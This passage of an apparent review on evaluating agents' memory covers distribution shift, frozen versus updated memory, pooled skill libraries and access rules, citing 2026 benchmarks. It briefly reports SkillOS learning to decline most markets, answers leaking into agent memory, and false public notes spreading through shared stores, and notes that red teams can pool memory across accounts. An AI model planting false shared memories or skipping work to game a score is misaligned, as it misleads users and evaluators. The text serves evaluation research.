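A-Evolve lets one model edit the harness freely after reading the two most recent batches. An evaluator who stopped its security stream after the first stage would have reported a loss of two challenges out of 80. That is weak evidence of harm, but even a cautious evaluator would have concluded that memory made no difference. In the final stage, the agent solved 14 more of the 61 challenges than static Sonnet did.

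SkillOS shows the opposite pattern on the markets, and its average over the whole stream hides both the rise and the fall. Between the second and fourth stages, its stored instructions more than doubled in length, while the share of markets it traded on fell from 47.2 to 3.5 percent. In the final stage, it skipped 248 markets that static Sonnet got right and gained only five correct answers elsewhere. The two agents did equally well on the markets they both answered. SkillOS had in effect learned to stop answering. Its final prompt contained 23 more rules for skipping markets than against it.

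Memory growth doesn't fully explain this. Stored instructions grew in all 16 combinations of method and stream that Liu and colleagues examined, but only four did worse overall than static Sonnet. The markets also changed. In the first quarter of the stream, 14.1 percent of markets were close to even, with a price between 0.4 and 0.6 for the leading outcome. This share was 65.5 percent in the third quarter and 47.8 percent in the fourth, so a rule to skip uncertain markets would have done little harm at first but a great deal later.

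A further test could help separate the two explanations. The evaluator would keep some early markets out of the stream and give them to the agent with its final memory. If the agent did badly on them too, that would mean its memory had got worse. If it did well, the change in the markets would be the more likely cause.

### Learning to answer more often

The largest gain in the study, from 22.2 to 80.9 percent on the markets, is mostly a greater willingness to answer. PolyBench counts a declined market as wrong, so

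accuracy = coverage × accuracy on traded markets,

where coverage is the share of markets on which the agent trades. Static Sonnet traded on 31.5 percent of the markets and was right on about 70.5 percent of those. The full system traded on 97.9 percent and was right on 82.6 percent.

If static Sonnet had traded as often as the full system and kept its usual accuracy, it would have scored 0.979 × 70.5, or about 69 percent. Trading more often would then account for about 47 of the 59 points gained, and better judgement for the other 12. This is only an estimate, since the markets that static Sonnet declined may have been harder than the ones it traded.

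Liu and colleagues note that they did not test a static model that always answers. If instructing the model to always answer raised its score to 69 percent, most of the gain would not require memory. They did test a simple rule that always buys the highest-priced outcome, which was right 72.0 percent of the time. The full system beat this rule by 8.9 points, so it did more than choose the outcome the market favored.

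The gain would look much smaller in a deployment where an agent may decline a doubtful bet without penalty. Starting from a nominal $5,000, the full system made a simulated profit of $881 and static Sonnet made $403, with overlapping confidence intervals. The rule that followed the crowd was 72 percent accurate but lost $5,348.

### Answers that reached the memory too early

In the forecasting stream, the full system scored 47.3 percent and static Sonnet scored 31.0 percent, but Liu and colleagues warn that some answers were exposed before the events. Five answers reached the model that revised A-Evolve's harness, and another method's notes included answers that should still have been secret. The search tools also had inconsistent cut-off dates. When a question had no creation date, Liu and colleagues assumed it was created seven days before the outcome. The general search tool allowed pages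 dated up to seven days after that assumed date, so it could return pages from the day of the outcome.

Removing 35 affected questions did not change the order of the three best methods. But it could not undo the leaked answers' effect on the memories, and an answer that has influenced a note can affect every later task. A leak therefore does more damage in a task stream than in a set of independent questions, where it affects only one score. Liu and colleagues call the forecasting results exploratory for this reason. The market stream may have a similar problem, because an archived index of past attempts includes the outcome of every task and nobody has established whether an agent read it early.

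### Measuring distribution shift

To measure how much the tasks had changed, Liu and colleagues used the energy distance. It starts from a distance between two tasks, which averages their differences over several properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For markets, the properties include the topic, the highest price and the time until the outcome. The energy distance between two sets of tasks *A* and *B* is

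*E*(*A*, *B*) = 2 × *d*(*A*, *B*) − *d*(*A*, *A*) − *d*(*B*, *B*),

where *d*(*A*, *B*) is the average distance between a task from *A* and a task from *B*, and *d*(*A*, *A*) is the average distance between two tasks from *A*.

In the earlier example, the deployment has half bug fixes and half questions, while the benchmark has 90 percent bug fixes and 10 percent questions. If the kind of task is the only property, two tasks have distance 0 when they are of the same kind and 1 otherwise. For large sets, *d*(*A*, *B*) is 0.5, *d*(*A*, *A*) is 0.5 and *d*(*B*, *B*) is 0.18, so *E* = 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. Two sets with the same distribution have an energy distance of about zero, however varied the tasks within them are. Unlike total variation, energy distance can use prices and dates without first sorting them into categories.

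Measuring shift also requires a reference period. Liu and colleagues calculated the average distance between batches that were one apart, two apart and so on. As the reference period, they used the longest gap up to which this distance was statistically indistinguishable from the distance between neighbouring batches. By this rule, the mix of markets stayed roughly stable for 400 tasks and the mix of forecasting questions for 120. The reference period for the security stream was only 20 challenges, too few for a reliable estimate.

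### Freezing the harness

Liu and colleagues then tested whether continued revision matters when tasks change. They copied a harness at some point in its history, stopped revising the copy, and ran it on the same later batches as the version that was still being revised. The table compares the frozen copies with the continuing version. A negative correlation means that the frozen copies fell further behind on batches that differed more from the tasks before the freeze.

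| Stream and method | Frozen after batch | Later batches compared | Frozen minus continuing, in points | Correlation with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets, multi-agent | 6, 7, 22 and 40 | 41 | −7.0 | −0.86 |
| Markets, A-Evolve | 7 and 22 | 22 | +0.8 | −0.64 |
| Security, multi-agent | 3 and 9 | 7 | −12.1 | +0.33 |
| Security, A-Evolve | 3 | 4 | −15.0 | −0.95 |

Frozen harnesses scored 5.6 points lower on average, and the overall correlation with shift was −0.53. A-Evolve's result on the markets provides little evidence about continued revision, because A-Evolve made no revisions after batch 20. The copy frozen after batch 22 was therefore the same as the continuing harness, and half of the comparisons in that row measure only chance variation.

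A frozen harness can fall behind one that keeps learning even if it has not become outdated. To account for this, Liu and colleagues compared early and late frozen copies of the multi-agent harness on the same market batches. The early copy's extra loss was greater on batches that had moved further from its experience, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 in magnitude. The difference in experience between two copies is the same for every batch, so this is good evidence that shift itself matters. However, it comes from only ten batches per pair of copies, and from one method on 17 days of markets.

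### Environments that change without notice

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReScopeBench, which was built to test what happens when an environment changes after an agent has learned how it works. The three streams can't show this. ReScopeBench has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema's booking system and a tool for managing servers. Each application has a stream of 16, 24 or 32 tasks and changes one to three times, and the agent isn't told. In the cinema, for example, new showtimes replace several old ones before the ninth task, and the rules about which sales channels may offer certain prices change before the seventeenth.

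Most of what the agent knew is still true after each change, so it should revise part of its memory and keep the rest. Many operations also draw on a limited budget, which keeps the agent from exploring the whole application again for every task. Huang and colleagues tested 20 models, each with and without memory.

| Model | Average score without memory | Average score with memory | With memory, first task after a change |
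|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Average of all 20 | 18.4 | 59.8 | 35.6 |

All 20 models scored higher with memory. As in Continual Learning Bench, the tasks share knowledge by design, so the average 41-point gain probably overstates what most deployed agents would gain. The budgets add to the overstatement, because an agent such as the coding agent can search its repository freely.

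When files or records moved, the gain fell by 36.0 points on the first affected task but had almost fully recovered by the fourth. When an operation started to require different tools, the gain fell by 36.6 points and was still 8.7 points short of full recovery by the fourth task. Only two applications had tool changes, so the slower recovery may reflect those applications more than the kind of change.

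Huang and colleagues also inspected the agents' memories and found that the agents were better at keeping valid knowledge than at correcting outdated knowledge. In 487 cases, a model had correctly recorded the relevant facts before they changed. On average, its memory contained 21 percent of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65 percent after the fourth. It kept about 90 percent of the facts that were still true.

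Some corrections were incomplete. One Qwen model wrote the new identifiers for a set of delivery folders into its notes but left the old ones in a skill. An agent with conflicting entries in memory may succeed or fail on the next task depending on which one it reads.

### Old skills on new websites

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) studied larger changes. Agents learned skills on one version of a website and then used them on another, where the same 355 tasks were still possible. The three pairs were GitLab 12.0 (2019) and GitLab 16.0 (2023), two major versions of the shop software Magento, and a single WordPress site with two different designs. Some tests also altered the structure of the pages, and others added a pop-up that blocked the page until the agent closed it. The table gives the success rates of four methods in percent.

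| Method | Old site | New site | New site, altered pages | New site, pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 41.8 | 33.2 | 15.8 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 19.1 |

Across the methods and both versions of the sites, success averaged 41.0 percent on unaltered pages, 35.2 percent on altered pages and 18.7 percent with the pop-up. These declines don't show how much of the gain from skills was lost, because the main comparison doesn't include an agent without skills. A pop-up would hinder that agent too, and some of the new sites may be harder to use.

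Outdated skills probably explain only part of the decline. On the unaltered new sites, ASI called a learned skill about once in ten tasks, and 13.5 percent of those calls failed. Failed calls so affected only one or two tasks in a hundred, but success fell by almost 12 percentage points. The agent also stopped calling some useful skills, which may explain some of the remaining decline. In a separate comparison with GPT-5 mini, Chen and colleagues had the agent check which actions were possible on the current page before choosing one. This raised ASI's average success from 37.9 to 41.3 percent with the same skills.

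The size of the change also matters. The GitLab agents faced four years of development at once, whereas a deployed agent would usually encounter those changes one release at a time and could revise its skills between releases. SkillShift-Bench is a better model of an agent that starts with a fixed skill library and then has to use a much newer version of the website.

### Outdated procedures that did no harm

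A procedure can be wrong for a task without causing an error. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small Qwen model a stored shopping procedure: find the cheapest valid product in each category and add up the prices. The tasks then changed so that this procedure was no longer enough. In one task, the cheapest almonds and rice crackers cost $4 each, but another pair at $6 each came with a $5 discount on the pair. Following the procedure would cost $8, while the best purchase cost $7.

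In the main experiment, the model did each of eight tasks four times: with the original procedure, with a paraphrase, with a version adapted to tables, and with no procedure. None of the 32 answers contained the error that Cao had predicted from the outdated procedure. For example, the model chose the $7 purchase in all four versions of the discount task.

An earlier pilot was less reassuring. Asked to buy four packs of almonds and three of rice crackers, the model gave the correct total of $20.00 without a procedure but $36.80 with either of two procedures, because it chose almonds at $7.40 instead of $3.20. Both procedures included the instruction to take the cheapest product, so the model was not following outdated advice, and follow-up tests did not reproduce any consistent cause. Cao therefore distinguishes between a mismatch of memory and task, an error, and an error caused by memory.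 Showing that memory caused an error requires at least a comparison without memory.

The 32 answers come from one small model with one attempt each, so they can't rule out occasional interference. The prompts also stated every price and discount rule. The coding agent's outdated script was more harmful because the developer's request didn't mention that the files had moved, and the agent had to search for them. The old price column in Continual Learning Bench is even harder to detect because it returns plausible numbers and no error. Outdated memory is probably most harmful when checking the facts takes a lot of work and nothing prompts the agent to do it.

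### Choosing the length and the schedule of changes

The stream should have at least as many tasks as the agent will do in the period the claim covers. If the coding agent does ten tasks a week and the company wants to know how it will perform after six months, the stream needs about 260 tasks. If the company clears the agent's memory every three months, 130 are enough.

Each stage of the stream also needs enough tasks to show whether the gain has changed. If *d* is the share of tasks on which the runs with and without memory give different results, and *n* is the number of tasks in the stage, the margin of error for a small gain is roughly

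margin ≈ 2 × √(*d* / *n*).

With *d* = 0.2, a stage of 80 tasks has a margin of 10 points, so A-Evolve's early loss of 2.5 points is well within it. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 320 tasks. The formula treats tasks as independent and ignores differences between repeated runs, so the true margin is larger.

To measure changes in its mix of tasks, the company can calculate the energy distance between batches of its own logs, as Liu and colleagues did. If the mix stays stable for about 100 tasks at a time, the stream should cover several such periods. Some deployments may need less coverage of such changes. RealClawBench, for instance, matched one organisation's later sessions about as well as its earlier ones.

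Changes in the environment show up elsewhere, such as in the repository's history, database migrations and tools' release notes. The company should count only those that would make a note in the agent's memory wrong, such as a moved file or a renamed command. If it finds 12 in six months, the agent encounters one about every 22 tasks. Timing also matters because these changes often come in clusters, as when a migration changes ten tables in one weekend. For each change, the company should record how much of the memory it affects and whether the agent would see an error message.

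The most faithful stream replays the company's history. The harness presents the tasks in their original order and restores the repository to its state on each task's date, which preserves both kinds of change. As the forecasting stream showed, the agent must not have access to anything written after that date, including the commit that solved the task.

### Comparing frozen with continuing memory

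Comparing three agents on the same later tasks shows whether a gain lasts and whether the memory needs continued updates to sustain it. One agent has no memory, one has a memory frozen at a certain point, and one keeps updating its memory. Suppose they score as follows.

| Run | Just after the freeze | 200 tasks later |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40 | 35 |
| Frozen memory | 52 | 39 |
| Continuing memory | 52 | 45 |

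All three scores fall because the later tasks are harder. The gain from the frozen memory drops from 12 points to 4. The continuing memory still adds 10 points, 6 of which come from updates made after the freeze. Some of those updates correct old notes and others add new ones, and the scores alone don't show how much each kind contributes. Running the later tasks in the old environment, where that is possible, would show whether the frozen memory became less useful because the environment changed or because the tasks did.

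The evaluator should freeze the memory at several points, since any single point may fall just before a large change. A vendor that sells an agent with a fixed skill library should use the results from the frozen runs. The continuing run is the right guide if the agent keeps writing to its memory in use.

### When stability or frequent change misleads

A stable stream overstates lasting gains when the deployment changes and the agent doesn't revise its memory well enough. The bias is largest for agents that rely on exact procedures, such as scripts with fixed paths. It is small when most of what the agent learns remains true, as with the note about the test suite, or when the current task clearly shows what has changed.

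A stream can understate the gain from learning if it is too short for useful lessons to accumulate, as in A-Evolve's security stream, or if it changes much more often than the deployment does. Suppose memory normally adds 40 points, and each change lowers this gain by 36, 24 and 12 points on the next three tasks, a total of 72. The average gain is then 40 − 72/8 = 31 points if a change comes every eight tasks, as in the ReScopeBench streams that change more than once, and more than 39 points if a change comes every 100 tasks.

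An inability argument therefore needs a long stream with no more change than an attacker would face. A company's network may stay largely the same for weeks unless its defenders notice the attack and replace passwords or fix the weakness. An attacker can also save copies of the agent's memory and return to the best one. On the market stream, SkillOS ended 20.7 points below static Sonnet, but a copy of its memory saved during the second stage might have kept much of the earlier 19.6-point gain when used on similar markets. Evaluators should save the memory at regular intervals and base the argument on the copy that performs best. They should test that copy again on new tasks, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be too high.

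## Pooling memory across users

So far, everything in the coding agent's memory has come from one stream of tasks. If each of the company's forty developers has such an agent, somebody must decide whose work goes into which memory. Three arrangements are common. With private memory, each agent reads only notes from its own user's work. With team memory, several people's agents read and write the same notes, usually about one project. With a pooled skill library, a provider collects sessions from all its users, extracts procedures from them and sends these to every agent, including new users' agents.

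Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, combines the first two. GitHub (2026) let its coding and code-review agents share notes about a repository. The agents check each note against the current code before using it, and the notes expire after 28 days. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) added personal preferences, such as a preferred commit style, which apply only to that developer but across repositories. Copilot would store the note about the hanging test suite with the repository and a developer's wish to have every change explained with that developer's preferences.

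### What pooling does to rare tasks

Pooling matters most for tasks that each user seldom meets. Suppose one task in a thousand is the renewal of an expired certificate, and a user does 200 tasks. Private memory can help with renewals only if the user meets at least two, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ ≈ 1 − 0.819 − 0.164 = 0.017,

or 1.7 percent. A thousand such users together do 200,000 tasks and meet about 200 renewals. With private memories, only about 19 of the 200 follow an earlier renewal by the same user. With one common memory, 199 follow an earlier renewal by somebody. Even the forty developers, with 8,000 tasks between them, would meet about eight.

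One rare task type has little effect on the average gain, but many together can have a larger one. If 200 such types make up a fifth of everyone's work, pooling raises recurrence by about 18 percentage points. The earlier illustrative values were a gain of 20 points on tasks with a useful precedent and a loss of 2 points on the rest. With those values, the increase in recurrence adds about 4 points to the average gain.

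The calculation assumes that tasks arrive independently, that agents keep useful records, and that users may share them. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If one person renews everybody's certificates, that person handles all 200 cases and private memory is enough. If all the certificates expire on the same morning, every agent faces the task before any has recorded a solution. The result is less sensitive to the other two assumptions. If only one record in ten is useful and half the users refuse to share, about ten useful records remain. But those records must also work for other users, and a note about where one company stores its certificates won't help another company.

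### How ShareMem separates procedures from preferences

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares private and pooled memory. Its system, ShareMem, gives each user's agent a private store of preferences and a private store of experiences, which are reusable procedures. A third, shared store holds experiences from all users. After suitable sessions, a language model updates the user's private experiences. If it changes any of them, a second step determines what to change in the shared store.

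Both steps include an instruction to replace personal details with blanks. A shared procedure for ordering a drink, for example, should tell the agent to look up the preferred temperature without recording anyone's choice. Before a task, the agent receives up to five experiences, chosen from its own store and the shared store combined. It can look up preferences as often as it needs to, but only in its own user's store.

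The researchers tested ShareMem in three settings.

| Setting | Users | Test tasks | Source of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, actions on recorded web pages | 20 simulated | 252 | human demonstrations |
| VitaBench 2.0, deliveries, in-store services and travel | 56 in the benchmark | 771 | the agents' own fully successful attempts |
| MemoryCode, programming under personal style rules | three groups of 20 dialogues, each treated as a user | 395, 413 and 420 | earlier sessions |

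The next table shows how many points two kinds of sharing added to the score obtained with private memory. ShareMem shares only experiences. The Share-all variant also retrieves other users' preferences, labelled as belonging to those users. Mind2Web has no preferences to share.

| Model | Mind2Web, ShareMem | VitaBench, ShareMem | VitaBench, Share-all | MemoryCode, ShareMem | MemoryCode, Share-all |
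|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | +4.10 | +2.16 | −1.03 | +2.91 | +0.97 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +3.79 | +2.46 | +1.42 | +0.16 | −1.16 |
| Gemma 4-26B | +2.46 | +1.34 | −0.09 | +1.39 | −6.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.35 | +1.25 | +1.08 | +0.94 | −5.09 |

ShareMem beat private memory in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 3.2 points on Mind2Web, 1.8 on VitaBench and 1.4 on MemoryCode. On Mind2Web, private experience added 7.3 points to the score without memory, so sharing accounted for about a third of the total gain. On VitaBench, an agent's own experience added at most one point to its score with preferences alone, and other users' experience added more.

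### Scarce experience and poor sources

The design of the Mind2Web test favours sharing. The researchers gave each website's demonstrations to one simulated user and its test tasks to another, so no user had their own experience of the website they were tested on. They then redistributed the same demonstrations and tasks among the users and repeated the test with Qwen. The advantage of sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30 when users had their own experience of the website for about half of the test tasks, and sharing made no real difference (−0.13) when they had it for 99 percent. Sharing thus helped by filling gaps in users' own experience, and there are few such gaps in a deployment where people mostly repeat their own work.

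The advantage of sharing also depended on who produced the experience. When the researchers replaced all the human demonstrations with an agent's attempts, including its mistakes, ShareMem fell from 46.6 to 40.7 and private memory from 41.9 to 40.4, so the advantage shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Private memory probably lost less because it held only experience from other websites, which already mattered less.

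Deployed agents mostly learn from their own attempts, so the smaller figure may be closer to what a real pool would add without a filter. In another test, agents started with empty memories and stored only attempts that passed a quality threshold. Sharing added 0.7 points over private memory when half of an attempt's steps had to be correct and 3.1 points when nearly all did. Much of that increase came from private memory losing 2.6 points under the strict rule, because only about 23 of 252 attempts passed. ShareMem's best score was 39.0, at a 90 percent threshold, compared with 36.9 for the model without memory in the main test. The filter relied on the benchmark's correct answers, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

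Large public libraries can have quality problems too. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with access to 10,000 curated open-source skills. Two models gained 3.7 and 4.0 points, but the strongest, GPT-5.5, lost 1.7 points overall and 10 on the hard tasks. A library built from agents' past attempts at similar tasks helped all three models, by 1.4 to 7.8 points. The skills' relevance to the tasks seems to have mattered more than the number of contributors.

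A pool can also fill up with near-copies. In ShareMem's coding test, a version that only added experiences ended with more than 460 shared entries in each group, while the normal version, which merges and deletes, ended with 40, 17 and 1. The normal version scored higher every time. The prompt has room for only five experiences, so similar entries probably crowd out more useful ones. A single entry was enough in one group, which also suggests that the coding test had few procedures worth sharing.

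### Other people's preferences

Mixing kinds of work can cause interference within one user's memory, and pooling adds interference between users. The Share-all prompt states that only the current user's preferences are authoritative, and the method normally reserves at least seven of the ten places for retrieved preferences for that user. Gemma and Gemini still scored more than five points lower on MemoryCode with Share-all than with private memory. When the researchers removed the reserved places and ranked all preferences by similarity, fewer than two in ten retrieved preferences belonged to the current user, and performance fell further.

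When users share a memory pool, an agent can apply one user's preferences to another. One agent booked a business-class flight for a user who needed economy, because another user preferred business class. Another ordered hot milk tea for a user whose own memory specified extra ice. Hu and colleagues audited failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. They confirmed this kind of error in 3.5 percent of those tasks on VitaBench and 3.4 percent on MemoryCode, where the share for Gemma was 10.7 percent. The true rates may be higher, because a language model selected the cases for review and nobody measured how many it missed.

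ShareMem avoided these losses by sharing procedures but not preferences, so the losses aren't evidence against pooling procedures. But procedures and preferences aren't always easy to distinguish. "Run the linter before committing" may be a rule of the repository or one developer's habit. If the model stores a habit as a rule, colleagues' agents will follow it too.

### SkillClaw's nightly loop

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pooled skill library for OpenClaw agents. During the day, the system records each session, including tool calls and error messages. It groups the sessions by the skills they used, so that successes and failures with the same skill appear together. An agent then improves the skill, creates a new one or leaves the library unchanged. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day in idle user environments. It keeps the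 new version only if that version does better, and all users receive the updated library the next morning.

The evidence comes from eight simulated users working on WildClawBench tasks over six days. Qwen3-Max did the tasks, the revisions and the validation. The paper reports scores for four of the benchmark's six categories, and scores rose in all four. The last column shows how much of each rise came after a night when, according to the paper's log, the system had no new skill and only retested the existing library.

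| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Rise | Part after a night without a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0 | 60.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7 | 34.6 | 11.8 | 4.6 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6 | 21.8 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

All of the rise in safety and more than a third of the rise in search may therefore be due to chance. Because the procedure keeps the best result so far, luck in a retest can raise the reported score but never lower it. The other rises followed real changes, such as a new skill that checks whether input files exist.

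Ma and colleagues argue that one user rarely produces enough evidence to distinguish a general improvement from a fix for that user's peculiar setup. This is plausible, but their study, which they call a small-scale test, has no condition in which each user's agent learns only from that user's sessions. It shows that a loop of this kind can improve a library, but not that eight users improve it more than one user would with the same number of sessions.

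They also claim that the library can't get worse, because it accepts only improvements. But *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a 2026 review of skill evaluations, points out that the effects of individual skills don't add up to the effect of a library. A new skill might pass its own test and still distract agents from an older one on somebody else's task.

### Access rules

Raw sessions can contain passwords, customer data and confidential plans, so *FederatedSkill* (2026) keeps them on the user's machine and sends out only proposed changes to skills, which the user can review. It warns that simply merging everyone's changes produces a general library that works poorly for users with different needs. *P-FedSkill* (2026) addresses this problem by giving each participant a personalised set of skills.

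AIM, a memory system from Microsoft, pools facts instead of skills. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, have a language model label each memory as public or private. User *u* can then read memory *m* if

*m* is public, or *m* is private and *u* owns it.

The database enforces this rule in every search, so a cleverly worded question can't retrieve somebody else's private memory. But the rule works only if the memories are labelled correctly. To test the labelling, Johnson and colleagues built MUMBench, a set of 672 synthetic interactions from 93 simulated users in coding, customer support, education and travel planning. Five models labelled between 89.5 and 96.0 percent of the memories correctly on average. At 96 percent, a store with 1,000 memories would have 40 wrong labels. Some would expose private facts to everyone, while others would hide facts that could have helped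 colleagues. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these two errors, although one is much more harmful than the other.

MUMBench tests whether a system stores, labels and retrieves memories correctly, but it doesn't measure how much users' later tasks improve. It shows that an agent in a pooled deployment may have less useful memory than you would expect from the number of users. AIM has only two levels, one user and all users, and Johnson and colleagues suggest adding groups in between.

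They also acknowledge that any user can add false public memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that a false shared note is worse than a false private one because every agent trusts the shared store, so an error can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain it. Copilot guards against false notes by comparing them with the code. GitHub (2026) planted notes that contradicted the code in test repositories, and Blockchain News reports that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the notes. This works for the location of a file but not for a claim such as "the client prefers short reports", which cannot be checked against code. Blockchain News also reports that only people with write access to a repository can create Copilot notes about it.

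### Adding agents or adding time

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that divide up one task among themselves, using a memory system called LLMA-Mem. Adding agents to such a team doesn't necessarily add experience, because all of them see the same stream of tasks, whereas each additional user supplies a new stream.

On 16 research tasks, teams of seven did better than single agents with all four models, on a score that combines the quality of the result with the quality of the teamwork. Larger teams didn't always score higher than smaller ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score was 57.8 for one agent, 62.6 for five and 62.2 for seven, and the team of seven used 6.4 times as many tokens as the single agent. Wu and colleagues conclude that a smaller team with good memory can outperform a larger one. For two of the models, the drops in score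 from smaller to larger teams were less than one point, which is weak evidence with 16 tasks. For three of the four models, the quality of the result alone differed by less than 1.3 points between one agent and seven.

A second experiment, more relevant to pooling, compared ways of sharing memory within a team of agents on coding tasks with Qwen3-32B. The combined score over the stream was 49.4 when each agent kept its own memory, 48.6 when the team shared one, 46.9 when agents kept their own records but shared procedures, and 48.0 without memory. Sharing only procedures scored lowest, although it resembles ShareMem, which did better than private memory. A likely reason is that team members have different jobs, so an agent that tests code may retrieve advice meant for the one that plans it. This problem is smaller among users who do similar work, but may be larger in a company whose lawyers,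 salespeople and programmers share one memory.

### Simulated users and live ones

Only one of these comparisons measured people at work.

| Study | Whose tasks | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| ShareMem (Hu and colleagues) | 20 simulated users, 56 benchmark users and 60 dialogues | pooled, private and no memory |
| SkillClaw (Ma and colleagues) | 8 simulated users | a shared library before and after revision |
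| AIM (Johnson and colleagues) | 93 simulated users | correct and incorrect handling of memories |
| LLMA-Mem (Wu and colleagues) | no separate users, teams of 1 to 7 agents | team sizes, and private and shared memory |
| Copilot (Blockchain News) | live developers | memory and no memory |

Blockchain News reports that in GitHub's test, developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) when it had memory and 83 percent when it didn't. This is good evidence that repository notes help in real use. Several people's work can contribute to those notes, but the test had no group with private notes, so the effect of pooling on the seven-point difference is unknown. No study here measured the effect of pooling separately from that of memory in general on a live population.

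### When one user's stream understates the gain

A single-user stream understates how much an agent could learn from pooled memory when many users face the same kinds of task, each user faces them too rarely for the agent to learn from that user alone, and a procedure that works for one user works for the others. The forty developers are a good example because they share a repository. With pooled memory, a new developer's agent would start with the note about the test suite, whereas in a single-user test it would need twenty minutes to find out the same thing. The bias is small for an analyst who runs the same queries every week.

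Pooling also changes what a cold start means for an inability argument, because an attacker who opens an account may receive a library that thousands of other people's sessions have improved. Suppose the agent with a score of 40 and a threshold of 50 benefited from memory as much as the average model did on Mind2Web. Private experience would raise its score to 47.3, and shared experience would raise it to 50.5, above the threshold. Evaluators should therefore start from the library a new user gets. They should also let the red team fill a pool from several accounts working on related targets, because rules that prevent strangers from sharing memory don't stop an attacker from sharing it between their own accounts.

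### When unrestricted pooling overstates it

A test that lets every agent read all notes overstates the gain from pooling if the deployment restricts access. In the certificate example, suppose the thousand users are split into teams of ten that share notes only within the team. Each team then has about two renewals, and the share of renewals with a precedent falls from 99.5 to about 57 percent. The test should use the deployment's access rules and any limit it sets on how long notes last.

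A test with unrestricted pooling also overstates the gain if its users have no conflicting preferences, as on Mind2Web, or if its pool contains human demonstrations while the deployment's pool will contain agents' own attempts. But a test that pools preferences along with procedures, as Share-all did, may understate the gain for a deployment that keeps preferences private.

An evaluator can check most of this with logs from a few dozen users. They give the same later tasks to agents with private memory, with memory pooled under the deployment's rules, and with no memory, all with the same limit on how much they can retrieve. They should report results separately for users with long and short histories, because an average over both can hide a large benefit to newcomers.

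## Matching tools, access and feedback

Tools and permissions affect whether an agent succeeds at a task, and they also determine what it can observe while it works, what it can save afterwards, and whether a saved procedure will run later. For example, a pooled library may give a new developer's agent a working release script on its first day, but the agent can use the script only if its account has permission to publish releases.

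Seeing what a tool did matters most when the tool does much of the work. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a simulated two-armed robot. In one harness, the model chose every movement. On four tasks that need precision, such as putting a peg in a hole, written lessons from up to 15 practice attempts raised its success rate from 11.3 to 82.5 percent. In another harness, the model could hand control to a separate robot-control model, which returned the number of steps taken, the robot's position and new camera images, but not the movements it had made. With this harness, lessons from earlier attempts at the same four tasks barely changed the success rate, probably because the agent could record only when it had called the tool and for how long, and the same call might work in one scene and fail in the next. A coding agent would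 learn equally little if it sent broken builds to an outside repair service and got back only the word "fixed".

What the agent can save depends on whether it may write and run code. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills supported by text, such as examples and templates, from skills supported by code. Code makes a procedure more repeatable, but someone has to test it, track its versions and maintain the packages it depends on. An agent that can't run code can't check a script before storing it. With only a text version of the procedure, an agent has to work through the steps each time, but it can adapt them if a tool is missing.

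### What to compare

| Condition | How it affects learning | What to find out about the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool set | Determines what the agent observes and which procedures it can repeat | Which tools can it call, and what do they return? |
| Network and accounts | A note about an internal service helps only an agent that can reach the service | What may its account read, and what may it change? |
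| Persistent files | Scripts and data can carry over even without a memory system | What remains when a task ends? |
| Time and cost limits | Memory may save just enough time to finish a task | How many steps, minutes or dollars does each task get? |
| Permission to create tools | The agent can turn a repeated procedure into a program or a connection to a service | May it install packages, save programs and schedule them? |

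Yao and colleagues deliberately matched access by withholding depth measurements, camera settings and object positions, because a physical robot would have to estimate these.

If files persist between tasks, an agent run without memory may still find a script it wrote for an earlier task. Subtracting its score from the score of the run with memory then understates the total gain from memory, because both runs had some. LifelongAgentBench and RealClawBench avoid this problem by resetting the environment for every task.

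Turn limits can bias the gain in the opposite direction. In Adaptive Auto-Harness, Liu and colleagues gave each agent up to 80 turns per task. On the 261 security challenges, static Sonnet reached the limit 104 times, while A-Evolve, which revises the harness, reached it 33 times and solved 21 more challenges. Some of A-Evolve's gain may come from finishing sooner. With a higher limit, static Sonnet might have solved some of the same challenges, and on those A-Evolve's memory would have saved money instead of raising the score. Liu and colleagues point out that these counts only describe when the agents stopped. To measure how much the limit matters, an evaluator would have to rerun both agents with more turns.

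### Which tools deployed agents use

The production trace that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the source of the figures on recurring jobs, also records which tools agents called. The table gives each tool's percentage of all calls for tasks that users started and for tasks that started automatically.

| Tool | User-triggered | Agent-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands | 48.7 | 81.5 |
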